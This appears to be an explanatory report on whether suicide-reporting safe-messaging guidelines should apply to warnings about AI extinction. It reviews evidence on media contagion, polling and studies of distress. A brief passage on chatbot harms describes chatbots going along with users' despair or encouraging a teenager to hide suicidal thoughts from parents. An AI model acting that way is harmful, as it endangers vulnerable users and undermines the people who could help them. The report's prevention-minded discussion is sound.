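# Safe messaging guidelines for AI catastrophe content and vulnerable audiences

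## What safe messaging is, and why it is raised for AI catastrophe content

Safe messaging is a set of rules for wording and presenting distressing content so that it does less harm to people at risk. The rules mostly concern how to tell a story, and rarely whether to tell it. Suicide-prevention organisations wrote the best-known version for journalists who report on suicide. Warnings that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity have reached a very large audience since September 2026. They pose a similar problem because they may hurt some of the people who hear them, even if those who issue them think everyone needs to hear them.

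In the United States, readers in distress can call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline, or text HOME to 741-741 to reach the Crisis Text Line. Readers elsewhere can start with a local crisis line, a doctor or the emergency number.

Safe messaging draws on two bodies of practice, one of which is suicide prevention. Suicides sometimes rise after certain kinds of news reports, so groups such as the World Health Organization have issued recommendations for the press. A reporter who follows them still reports the death but leaves out the method, does not attribute the death to a single cause, avoids sensational treatment, and says where to find help. The recommendations are based on the idea that a reader who is already thinking about suicide may identify with the person in the story and do the same.

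The other is crisis communication, which health agencies and emergency services use to tell the public about an outbreak, a flood or a chemical leak. Officials have to be honest about the danger, because softening a flood warning may get people killed, and they have to give people something useful to do about it. In suicide reporting, by contrast, an editor can leave out a detail because no reader needs it. AI catastrophe content fits neither model well, since it describes no act for a reader to copy and ordinary readers can't take any immediate step to protect themselves.

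### The content and its audience

AI catastrophe content means articles, videos, posts and talks saying that AI may kill humanity or permanently take away people's control over their own future. Gloomy stories about deepfakes or lost jobs do not count.

Warnings about AI catastrophe vary widely in tone. In 2023 leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023), the signatories kept it to twenty-two words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The statement has no imagery, date or odds. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that "it could kill us all by the end ...", in a post quoted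 in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that many executives sound more sensible in the press than they do in private. The same month the Society of Environmental Journalists posted an extract from a news article, *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), which opens with scenarios of a biological attack, a drone war, a nuclear explosion, or a slower decline in which AI hoards the world's resources and people go without food and medicine.

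All three refer to a risk or to what AI "could" do, and none describes extinction as certain. They differ in whether they give a deadline, whether they describe a scene, and how much more the speaker seems to know than the reader. These are matters of wording and presentation, so rules like those for safe messaging could at least apply to them.

A vulnerable audience consists of people who are more likely than others to be harmed by a message. It includes people with suicidal thoughts, depression or anxiety, and some, but not all, young people. The Jed Foundation, a US organisation that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, gives examples in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*. They include a young person with an emerging mental illness, a student-athlete who hides depression and a teenager afraid of being outed. The student-athlete and the teenager are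 both hiding something from the people around them. If parents and coaches can't identify them, someone writing a public post can't either.

A doctor giving bad news can watch the patient's face, slow down, and ask how they are taking it. Someone posting on X can't do this for their readers, and the post can spread wherever people share it. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post of 8 September had more than 150 million views by 10 September. One person can account for many views, so suppose that only 10 million people read a post, and that one in a hundred of them is having suicidal thoughts at the time. Then 100,000 people with suicidal thoughts have read it. The one in a hundred is an invented figure, but under most plausible rates a post read this widely would still reach vulnerable people. This calculation doesn't show whether the post harms them.

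### Chatbot harms are a separate problem

An article about AI's dangers can distress a reader who has never opened a chatbot. This risk is easy to confuse with the harm chatbots can do through what they say in conversation, which is the focus of much of the public discussion of AI and suicide. A chatbot may go along with a user's despair, or encourage a teenager to keep suicidal thoughts from their parents.

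Separate safety guidance covers chatbots. The Jed Foundation asks companies to build systems that detect acute distress and hand the user over to a crisis service, refuse any discussion of suicide methods, and keep those safeguards working through long sessions. It also says no one under 18 should have emotionally responsive chatbot companions. A UMass Chan Medical School tip sheet on using AI with people in a mental health crisis warns that the systems can make things up or respond in unexpected ways. It also cautions against sending police or an ambulance based on an AI's judgment that someone is at risk, since AI cannot accurately assess acute suicide risk.

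Almost none of this transfers to an article or a video, because nearly all of it depends on the system responding to one person. A video can't detect that a viewer has gone quiet. It can show a helpline, which is the most obvious safe-messaging measure for AI catastrophe content. But the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention organization, considers disclaimers and redirects insufficient even for chatbots, where more is possible. A helpline may still be worth including, but this is a reason not to expect much from it before looking at the evidence.

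The two problems overlap in places. Someone frightened by a video about extinction may well ask a chatbot about it, and then the chatbot's rules matter too. Therapists also report hearing about "AI anxiety" more often (Coleman, 2026, *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*), a term that can cover fears about work and the pace of change as well as fear of extinction.

### How the warnings reached a mass audience

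AI researchers shared estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)", for years before most people had heard of the practice. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped found the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

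The audience for warnings about AI catastrophe changed in September 2026. Coxon, who had resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on 8 September. The accusation became harder to dismiss as one employee's grievance when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied in public that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at greater than 10%, which he said was a personal estimate. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned.

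Axios described the result as an online panic. Its explanation was that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, while people outside hear it the way they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster just before takeoff. Readers can't tell from the number alone that it is a judgement rather than a measurement. That probably just confuses most of them, but it may be worse for someone prone to catastrophic thinking, because an insider's figure is hard for an outsider to dispute.

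Polling began within days. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain" when asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63%. About half thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. CBS News published a poll on 18 September, and its *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

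The 73% figure partly reflects the question's wording, since being "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen is a low bar. Only 37% told Public First that the risk was significant or worse. Other polls from the period asked about broader concerns. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The survey did not tie "risks" to extinction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October that 64% of respondents to a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research said AI is developing too fast. Someone could hold that view solely out of concern about jobs, and one person Ortutay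 and Sanders interviewed, a truck driver in Minnesota, does seem to be worried mainly about his own job.

Polls indicate that a good deal of this fear was there before Coxon and Hubinger. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the 53% who said more harm had hardly changed since March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, so whatever has happened since 2023 has not affected everyone alike.

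The 17% is probably the most interesting number for safe messaging. If the sample is representative, roughly 45 million American adults would answer "almost certain" when asked about the end of humanity. The real figure may well be lower, because some people taking online surveys carelessly pick extreme answers. These questions also don't measure distress, and someone who puts the odds at 2% can be more distressed than someone who expects the worst.

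### Whether a guideline for AI already exists

A couple of web searches found no published safe-messaging guideline for AI catastrophe content, though one may exist. There is advice on how to talk about AI risk persuasively, and some of it comes close to such a guideline.

The closest thing to safe messaging guidelines for AI catastrophe content is the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*. It recommends plain language, listening first and avoiding hyperbole. It also warns that a speaker who offers no source of hope will "just leave people feeling hopeless", and suggests mentioning government testing of AI models and the option of writing to elected representatives. A suicide-prevention specialist would agree with the advice about hope but object to how the guide handles suicide. It recommends bringing up real incidents, including one that involves ChatGPT and a suicidal teenager,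 but gives no advice on how to talk about suicide in front of people who may be thinking about it. It also doesn't mention helplines, content warnings or vulnerable readers.

The campaign group ControlAI gives similar advice in *Talking to friends and the public*, which recommends appearing calm, stressing that people can shape the outcome, and ending with concrete next steps. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public, goes further and argues that talking to people directly about the most severe risks will not build the movement that AI safety needs. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist for journalists that grew out of an analysis of more than 50 articles, warns against hype. Following it would mean cutting many robot pictures for the sake of accuracy.

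All of this advice serves some purpose other than the reader's safety. Campaign advice is meant to get the audience to act, and the checklist is meant to keep them from being misled. Safe messaging is meant to avoid leaving anyone worse off, including people who would never have written to their representative. These aims will often lead to the same choices, since a campaign gains nothing from an audience that feels hopeless. They conflict when a frightening line persuades most of an audience but harms a few, and the existing advice doesn't help a writer in that case.

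A writer who wants to protect those few people therefore has to borrow from guidance on suicide reporting and crisis communication, which was written for other dangers. Which of these practices carry over to AI catastrophe content, what evidence supports using them, and what are their drawbacks?

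## Suicide-reporting guidelines and the evidence behind them

The World Health Organization published its first guidelines for reporting on suicide in 2000 and now revises them with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Most national guidelines resemble them. The current edition, *Preventing suicide* (2023), contains fourteen recommendations for journalists and editors.

Four of the rules keep out details that a reader might copy or dwell on. Reporters should not describe the method, name or describe the place, use photographs, recordings or social media links, or report what a suicide note said. WHO advises against pictures because vulnerable readers can recall them much later, during a crisis of their own.

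Two more recommendations limit prominence. Editors should not make a suicide the top story or keep repeating it, and they should avoid sensational headlines. In practice, this means placing the story on an inside page or later in the bulletin, not running a live blog, and closing or moderating comments.

Three of the guidelines concern what a story implies about the death. Journalists should not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution to problems. They should not attribute a suicide to a single cause, because readers who have had the same trouble may then identify with the person who died. They should also take particular care when reporting celebrity suicides, because a glowing tribute can look like approval of the way the person died.

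Suicide-reporting guidelines recommend including where to find help, accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and stories of people who coped. WHO advises keeping the list of services short, because a long one leaves people unsure whom to call. It also advises against "myths versus facts" features, since readers tend to remember the myths.

The remaining two are meant to protect the people involved in making the story. Reporters should be careful when they interview bereaved relatives or people who have been suicidal, and news organisations should recognise that the work can affect their staff.

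WHO also warns that flooding a community with stories about suicide can do harm even when the stories are about prevention.

### How the Werther effect is thought to work

Most of these rules are meant to prevent the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after certain media reports of suicide. The sociologist David Phillips named it in 1974 after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero dies by suicide and which people at the time linked to a number of deaths. Phillips found 33 months in which a US newspaper had put a suicide on its front page, and suicides rose in 26 of them. (The opposite, a fall after stories of people coping with a suicidal crisis, is called the Papageno effect, and the evidence for it comes later.)

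Most research since Émile Durkheim has contradicted his view that imitation is too rare to change a country's suicide rate. In *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, Domaradzki (2021) reviewed 108 papers, of which 69 reported a harmful effect, 16 found no imitation, nine had mixed results and four found a protective effect. A tally like this can mislead because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't.

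The usual explanation starts with prominence, because a report has to reach people who are already at risk. There are many of them. One US survey estimated that 9.4 million adults, about 4%, had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. WHO cites an Austrian study in which the rise in suicides after a celebrity's death was larger in regions where the newspaper covering it had more readers. This is better evidence than timing alone, since a nationwide rise with some other cause should have affected every region.

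Next, the reader identifies with the person in the story, because they are similar in age, gender or circumstances, or because the reader admires them. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The werther effect of celebrity suicides*, studied daily deaths in South Korea from 2005 to 2018. Suicides rose by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports of celebrity suicides, and people reacted more strongly to the deaths of celebrities of their own gender.

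Detail about a suicide method matters because it makes someone who may have had only a vague wish to die think of a specific act. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* (Mestas and Arendt, 2024) describes such detail as a shortcut in the person's decision-making.

The last step is imitation, which tends to come quickly. According to WHO, the rise in suicides usually peaks within three days and levels off after about two weeks. Suicides don't then fall below their usual level, which suggests that these are extra deaths and not ones that would have happened a little later anyway.

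Nobody has followed individual readers through this whole sequence. The studies compare suicide totals for a city or a country, and researchers rarely know whether the people who died had seen the story. Frequent coverage may also act less directly, by making suicide look like an ordinary response to difficulty. The next section covers whether anything similar happens with content about AI, which gives readers no act to imitate.

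### The 2020 meta-analysis of harm

The best summary of the harm is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a review in the *BMJ* by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020). They included only studies that counted suicides before and after coverage of real deaths and stopped counting within two months. They found 31 such studies and based their main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

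After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, the suicide rate in the general population was 13% higher than researchers would expect without the coverage, over a typical follow-up of four weeks (rate ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.18). The whole interval is above 1, the value that would mean no change, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

When reports gave the method of a celebrity's suicide, deaths by that method rose by 30% (confidence interval 18% to 44%). I found no stronger evidence of imitation in this literature.

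 A bad season or a weak economy might raise suicides generally, but it wouldn't favour whichever method had just been in the news.

The 13% may be somewhat too high. Studies with small or null results seemed to be missing from the published record, and three of the fourteen studies behind the figure concerned the same celebrity. The estimated rise was 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only one of those three, and also 10% when they added the studies with a serious risk of bias.

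For reporting on suicide in general, they found no clear association, with a rate ratio of 1.002 (interval 0.997 to 1.008). This doesn't show that ordinary coverage is harmless, because the ratio is for each additional article, usually measured over a single day. If the effects multiply, fifty more articles would give a ratio of about 1.1, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.49. The studies also combined helpful and harmful articles. Mestas and Arendt, who looked at Austrian newspapers across a century, did find higher suicide rates when the volume of reporting was high, although much else changed in Austria over that time.

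None of the studies in the *BMJ* review scored articles against the guidelines, so the review doesn't show whether a carefully written report of a celebrity's death would have been safer. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Is the narrative the message?* (2022), which used 6,367 articles from the Toronto market. Suicides rose or levelled off in the weeks after articles about a celebrity's suicide, or about anyone else's if the method was included. Suicides declined after articles that offered help or hope and described no suicidal act. However, the first group contained 2,882 articles over four years, or about fourteen a week. Almost every week therefore came just after some of these articles, which makes it hard to attribute any change in suicides to one kind of story.

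### What changes after guidelines come out

Guidelines can only reduce this harm if journalists change what they write. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared periods before and after guidelines came out. Fourteen measured reporting quality by checking newspaper articles against individual recommendations. Three counted suicides, and two of those also measured reporting quality.

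Each risk ratio for reporting quality is the share of articles that followed a recommendation after the guidelines came out, divided by the share that followed it before. These ratios do not measure anyone's risk of dying. The ratio for leaving out the suicide method was 1.33, so if 45 in 100 articles left it out before, about 60 in 100 did afterwards.

| Recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
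|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 | 1.15–1.53 |
| Leave out the place | 7 | 1.12 | 0.90–1.38 |
| Leave out photographs, recordings and links | 11 | 0.99 | 0.94–1.04 |
| Leave out details of a note | 6 | 0.96 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Avoid top placement and repetition | 6 | 0.98 | 0.78–1.12 |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Avoid sensationalising, romanticising or normalising | 11 | 1.12 | 0.98–1.29 |
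| Avoid giving a single cause | 10 | 1.16 | 1.02–1.33 |
| Take care with celebrity deaths | 5 | 1.79 | 0.82–3.91 |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 | 0.92–13.10 |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 | 1.30–1.88 |
| Tell stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 | 0.83–5.03 |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | 5 | 1.03 | 1.00–1.06 |

Scotti Requena and colleagues found clear improvement on three recommendations: giving accurate facts, leaving out the method, and not blaming a single cause. The evidence for the third is weaker because the lower end of its confidence interval is barely above 1, which can easily happen by chance among thirteen comparisons, and small studies with large effects may have inflated the estimate.

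They showed no improvement in headlines or prominence. That is disappointing, since prominent coverage is supposed to trigger the Werther effect. This may be because the reporters who attend workshops often don't write the headline or choose the page.

A ratio near 1 can also mean that there was little left to fix. If 95% of articles already follow a rule, the ratio can't go above about 1.05. For helplines, a few more mentions can produce a huge ratio if hardly any articles included them before. The estimate of 3.48 is uncertain, with an interval that runs from a slight decline to a thirteenfold increase.

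A basic weakness of these before-and-after comparisons is that other things change too. In one South Korean study, the "after" period began eight and a half years after the guidelines came out, and attitudes to mental health may well have shifted by then. Coders also had to make judgments, such as whether an article oversimplified a death, and no study reported using the standard scoring tools for this.

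For suicides themselves, the pooled rate ratio was 0.97 (interval 0.84 to 1.11). The point estimate is a 3% fall, but the data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The three studies' results also differed so much that their average means little.

Guidelines could easily save lives without these three studies detecting it. If guidelines completely prevented a 13% rise in suicides lasting four weeks after one celebrity's death, the country's total for the year would be about 1% lower, and three studies with an interval this wide could not detect a change of that size.

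### Austria and Canada

The three studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, had different results. A particular kind of suicide became more common in Vienna in the mid-1980s, while newspapers were covering it sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and took them to the press. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck report in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* that these suicides and attempts dropped by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year and remained rather low through 1996.

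Cases in Vienna fell from 19 to 3, according to a 2024 scoping review of prevention measures. Numbers this small vary by chance, and campaigns tend to begin when the problem is at its worst, so some decline was likely anyway. But chance is unlikely to explain a decline that lasted nine years. The association had also asked newspapers to stop covering these deaths or to cover them as little as possible, so Vienna's result can't show what better wording alone would have achieved.

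Austria's national suicide rate also fell, and WHO notes that the effect was strongest in regions where the media cooperated closely. As with the newspaper circulation study, the regional pattern makes coincidence less likely.

The Canadian Psychiatric Association published guidelines in 2009, and *Changes in Suicide Reporting Quality and Deaths in Ontario* (2021) compares 988 articles from before and after. Ten harmful features became less common and messages of hope became four times as common, but the number of suicides did not change. According to the study, this may be because the association did not do enough to get the guidelines into newsrooms.

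In 2014, Canadian journalists published a guide of their own, called *Mindset*. Like the psychiatrists' guidelines, it advised leaving out details of methods, but it suggested that imitation after media reports does not happen and told reporters to "cover suicides the same way they cover murders". From 2015, researchers responded with forums, conference sessions and informal conversations with reporters. One of *Mindset*'s main authors eventually helped write the psychiatrists' updated guidelines, and the latest edition of *Mindset* acknowledges that contagion is real.

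Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*, compared Toronto coverage from before this effort with coverage from late 2018 onwards. The share of articles that mentioned a method fell from 52.7% to 17.9%, and the share that listed community resources rose from 1.1% to 28%. Reporting worsened in one respect, as the share of articles with simplistic explanations rose from 8.7% to 20.6%. Monthly suicides in the area averaged 62 in the later period, down from 70, but the decline was not statistically significant after adjustment for trends and other factors. The later period also included part of the pandemic.

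Sinyor and colleagues were still dissatisfied with the improved articles. In 2020 and 2021, more than half of the articles they classified were mainly about a death or an attempt, and fewer than 4% were about survival. An article can follow nearly every item on a checklist and still give readers the impression that people in crisis die.

Scotti Requena and colleagues attribute Austria's better result to cooperation with the media. They mention opposition from some Canadian journalists and point out that Australia, which involved the media in writing its guidelines, improved in areas where other countries did not. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because many of the studies don't describe efforts to promote the guidelines. Austria and Canada also differ in many other ways, and Austria's guidelines came out two decades before Canada's.

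### How newsrooms adopt the guidelines

Most guidelines are voluntary, although some countries have written them into journalists' codes of practice. Australia's programme sent people to brief and advise newsrooms, and the country's journalism schools teach the guidelines. In Guyana, editors from all the major media companies attended a one-day workshop. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* notes that the Associated Press Stylebook, which many US newsrooms follow, now advises against describing methods in detail.

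Newspapers don't always follow reporting guidelines. *Newspaper Adherence to Media Reporting Guidelines* examined how ten US newspapers covered the deaths of two celebrities who died by suicide in June 2018. None came close to following all fourteen guidelines on the researchers' list, and they rarely or never followed six of them. They did better on the second death, possibly because coverage of the first had drawn so much criticism. The type of publication may also matter. In *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting*, 65% of articles from Israeli tabloids mentioned the means of suicide, compared with 25% from Canadian broadsheets, though both countries improved over time.

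Some journalists in several countries have argued that the evidence for the guidelines is too weak to justify changing how they report. They have a point about the benefits of guidelines. The evidence that some kinds of reporting cause harm, especially reporting about celebrities and methods, is much stronger than the evidence that issuing guidelines reduces deaths. The University of Toronto's *Medicine Faculty Help Draft Guidelines for Reporting on Suicide* cites an estimate that guidelines prevent more than 40 suicides a year in Canada, but the Canadian studies are too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out.

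Scotti Requena and colleagues reply that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm and may do some good by improving reporting. The interval around their estimate doesn't exclude a rise in suicides, but nobody has convincingly explained how leaving the suicide method out of a story could cause one. Their argument is convincing for suicide reporting because readers lose very little when reporters follow the guidelines. It is less convincing for warnings about a danger to everyone, because a less prominent story or a milder headline might keep people who need the warning from seeing it.

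## What AI catastrophe content does to anxious, depressed and young audiences

The case for applying suicide-reporting practices to AI catastrophe content needs four things to be true:

1. The content makes some people distressed or hopeless.
2. That distress or hopelessness raises their risk of serious harm, such as suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) or a suicide attempt.
3. Changing how writers word and present the content lowers the risk.
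4. The changes cost little enough, in weaker warnings and lost freedom, to be worth making.

The argument fails if any of these is plainly false, but it can survive if some are only partly true. For example, if distress is common but rarely leads to anything worse, small measures such as adding a helpline would still make sense, but drastic ones such as burying the story would not. Pollsters have measured many times how worried people are about AI, but researchers know very little about how that worry affects them.

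### No act to imitate

The best evidence for suicide-reporting guidelines is the Werther effect, in which readers seem to identify with a person in a story and copy what that person did. A video about AI extinction normally has no such person or act, because extinction happens to everyone and a viewer can't copy it.

The 13% rise in suicides after celebrity suicides cannot be used to estimate the effect of warnings about AI. The rules about suicide methods, places and notes also do not apply to a piece about AI unless it mentions an actual suicide, as some pieces about chatbots do, in which case they apply in full.

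Readers might still copy an attitude. If someone posts that they have stopped saving for retirement because the world is about to end, a despairing reader might follow their example. This is speculation, and the evidence on celebrity deaths does little to support it.

The case for borrowing the guidelines has to rest on hopelessness and anxiety instead. These probably work more slowly than imitation, so any harm would lack the quick peak in suicides that helps researchers detect the Werther effect. The United States has about 13 suicides per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 3,400 in any four weeks, and chance alone can move that number by more than 100 in either direction. A 2% rise after a post like Jacob Coxon's would mean about 70 more deaths, too few to detect in the national count. A normal-looking count for September 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the warnings did no harm.

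### What surveys of fear measure

Americans have become more uneasy about AI, and young adults have changed their minds faster than most. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports the latest results from the Pew Research Center, which has asked about this since 2021. According to *美国年轻人对AI态度大转弯* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, 52% of adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% felt more excited than concerned. Among people aged 18 to 29, 55% felt more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group had.

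Worry about jobs seems to explain much of this. In the same survey, 73% of the youngest group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers. Pew finished its interviews more than two months before Coxon's post, so its figures can't reflect the September warnings.

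The polls taken after those warnings asked about extinction more directly, but they measured belief rather than fear. Landymore (2026) reported the *Politico* poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Some of the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk may be terrified, but others may have chosen "moderate" without feeling much fear.

A survey by Thriveworks, a therapy provider, comes closer to measuring distress. It found that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). Thriveworks has a commercial interest in the result, and respondents may have been anxious about deepfakes, their jobs or the end of the world.

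### Experiments with extinction messages

Surveys can't show whether the content causes the fear, because frightened people may also seek out frightening content. Researchers can test this with experiments, and they have now run several that exposed people to messages about AI catastrophe.

The largest set of experiments comes from Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, who ran three online with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present-day threats. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

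Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts. Their main aim was to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. They gave 718 people neutral explanatory articles in two versions, and the version made little or no difference. To check that one reading session could change views at all, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One extract compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons and warned that time was running out. Readers answered questions about losing control of AI, its effect on society and similar matters before and after reading the packet, and their answers shifted substantially.

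An event at Harvard University in March 2026 had a similar effect on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70% if AI development continues unimpeded. Of the attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

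Soares co-wrote the book, the audience chose to come, and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift is somewhat doubtful. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible, because people who have heard an argument many times have less to learn from hearing it again. This difference matters for safe messaging because Coxon's post must have reached a great many newcomers.

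Together these experiments are good evidence that AI catastrophe content changes beliefs, but people can change their beliefs without becoming distressed. Someone who leaves a lecture thinking the risk is 70% may feel dread, relief that other people take the problem seriously, or not much at all. To test whether the content distresses people, an experiment would have to measure anxiety, mood and hopelessness, preferably again a few weeks later, and include enough people who were already depressed or anxious to tell whether they react differently.

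### What frightened people and their therapists describe

Some people say that AI catastrophe content has frightened them badly. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) quotes a user who was "genuinely terrified" after following expert discussion of AI risk, and who named that content as the trigger. The idea of systems vastly better than humans led this person to question their own existence and to panic about dying young. One post shows that this reaction happens, but it can't show how common it is.

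Other despair about AI has a less certain source. In *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, which reports interviews about using ChatGPT, one student said "We are doomed," described deep despair, and asked what they should do if AI can do everything much better. That sounds at least as much like a fear of being useless as a fear of being killed. One participant also said they could not share these feelings with others, which is more worrying for prevention.

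Coleman cites Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, who told *The New York Times* that fears about AI now come up regularly in her work, including among clients outside the technology industry. Thompson said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. A Silicon Valley therapist is an unrepresentative observer, and therapists see only people who have sought help, so accounts like hers are better evidence that such patients exist than of how many there are.

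In the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) sorts fears about AI into five kinds: falling behind the technology, losing one's job or role, being watched or judged by opaque systems, the blurring line between people and machines, and catastrophe. Jo thinks media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen the fear of catastrophe. AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis, and Jo finds only limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms, but treats it as a source of stress that can worsen problems a person already has.

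If Jo is right, the reactions of a small group matter more than the average reader's. That fits the logic of safe messaging, but it also means that a study of ordinary adults could find almost no harm on average and miss the harm to that group.

Youth may be a poor guide to who those people are. Jo cites research in which AI anxiety was particularly high among people over 60 and retirees, while young adults worried more about jobs and careers. The questionnaire Jo presents as the main tool for measuring AI anxiety is of limited use here because it has no separate section on extinction. It covers learning about AI, losing work to it, its wider social effects and fear of humanlike machines.

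### Worry, impairment and suicidality

Someone can worry a great deal about AI and still be well. Worry is a reasonable response for anyone who believes Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk. Jo advises clinicians to ask whether the fear has grown out of proportion to the threat, and whether the patient has started avoiding work, information or other people because of it. Clinicians should also ask about consequences such as poor sleep, withdrawal, falling performance at work or school, and suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

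In *AI and mental health*, the British mental health charity Mind says that people may feel hopeless or scared about what AI means for their future, and that there is no right or wrong way to feel. It points people towards a doctor, a helpline or peer support if worries about AI make everyday life hard.

Worry, impairment and suicidality are different outcomes, and the evidence linking them to AI is uneven. Polls cover worry very well. The evidence of impairment, meaning trouble with sleep, work or relationships, is mostly anecdotal, and there is almost no evidence on suicidality. A news report that someone who died by suicide had been afraid of AI would not fill that gap, because suicide usually has several causes acting together and a single case can't show what would have happened without the fear.

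### People who work on the problem

If thinking about AI catastrophe harms people, the harm should be visible among those who do it all day. Spencer Greenberg has described a survey of 80 people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider important. The typical respondent reported six psychological problems. 52% said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 22% reported a fear of death. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Chronic strain was more common, with people continuing to work but unable to rest.

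These rates look less alarming when compared with those of doctoral students and other early-career academics, who are also ambitious young people in demanding jobs. A participant in an online discussion of the survey used an AI model to collect the academics' figures.

| Problem | Survey of 80 | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% find it difficult | 78% of PhD students rank work–life balance among their top five concerns |
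| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of PhD students have such thoughts frequently |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms of anxiety |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
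| Thoughts of leaving | 45% considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns |

The participant concluded that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers may account for much of the distress, and that people in the field might prefer the more flattering explanation that they are responsible for the fate of the world. Someone else drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, arguing that academia has poor pay and too few jobs while AI safety is comparatively well funded, yet people in AI safety are just as unhappy, so something else must be causing their distress.

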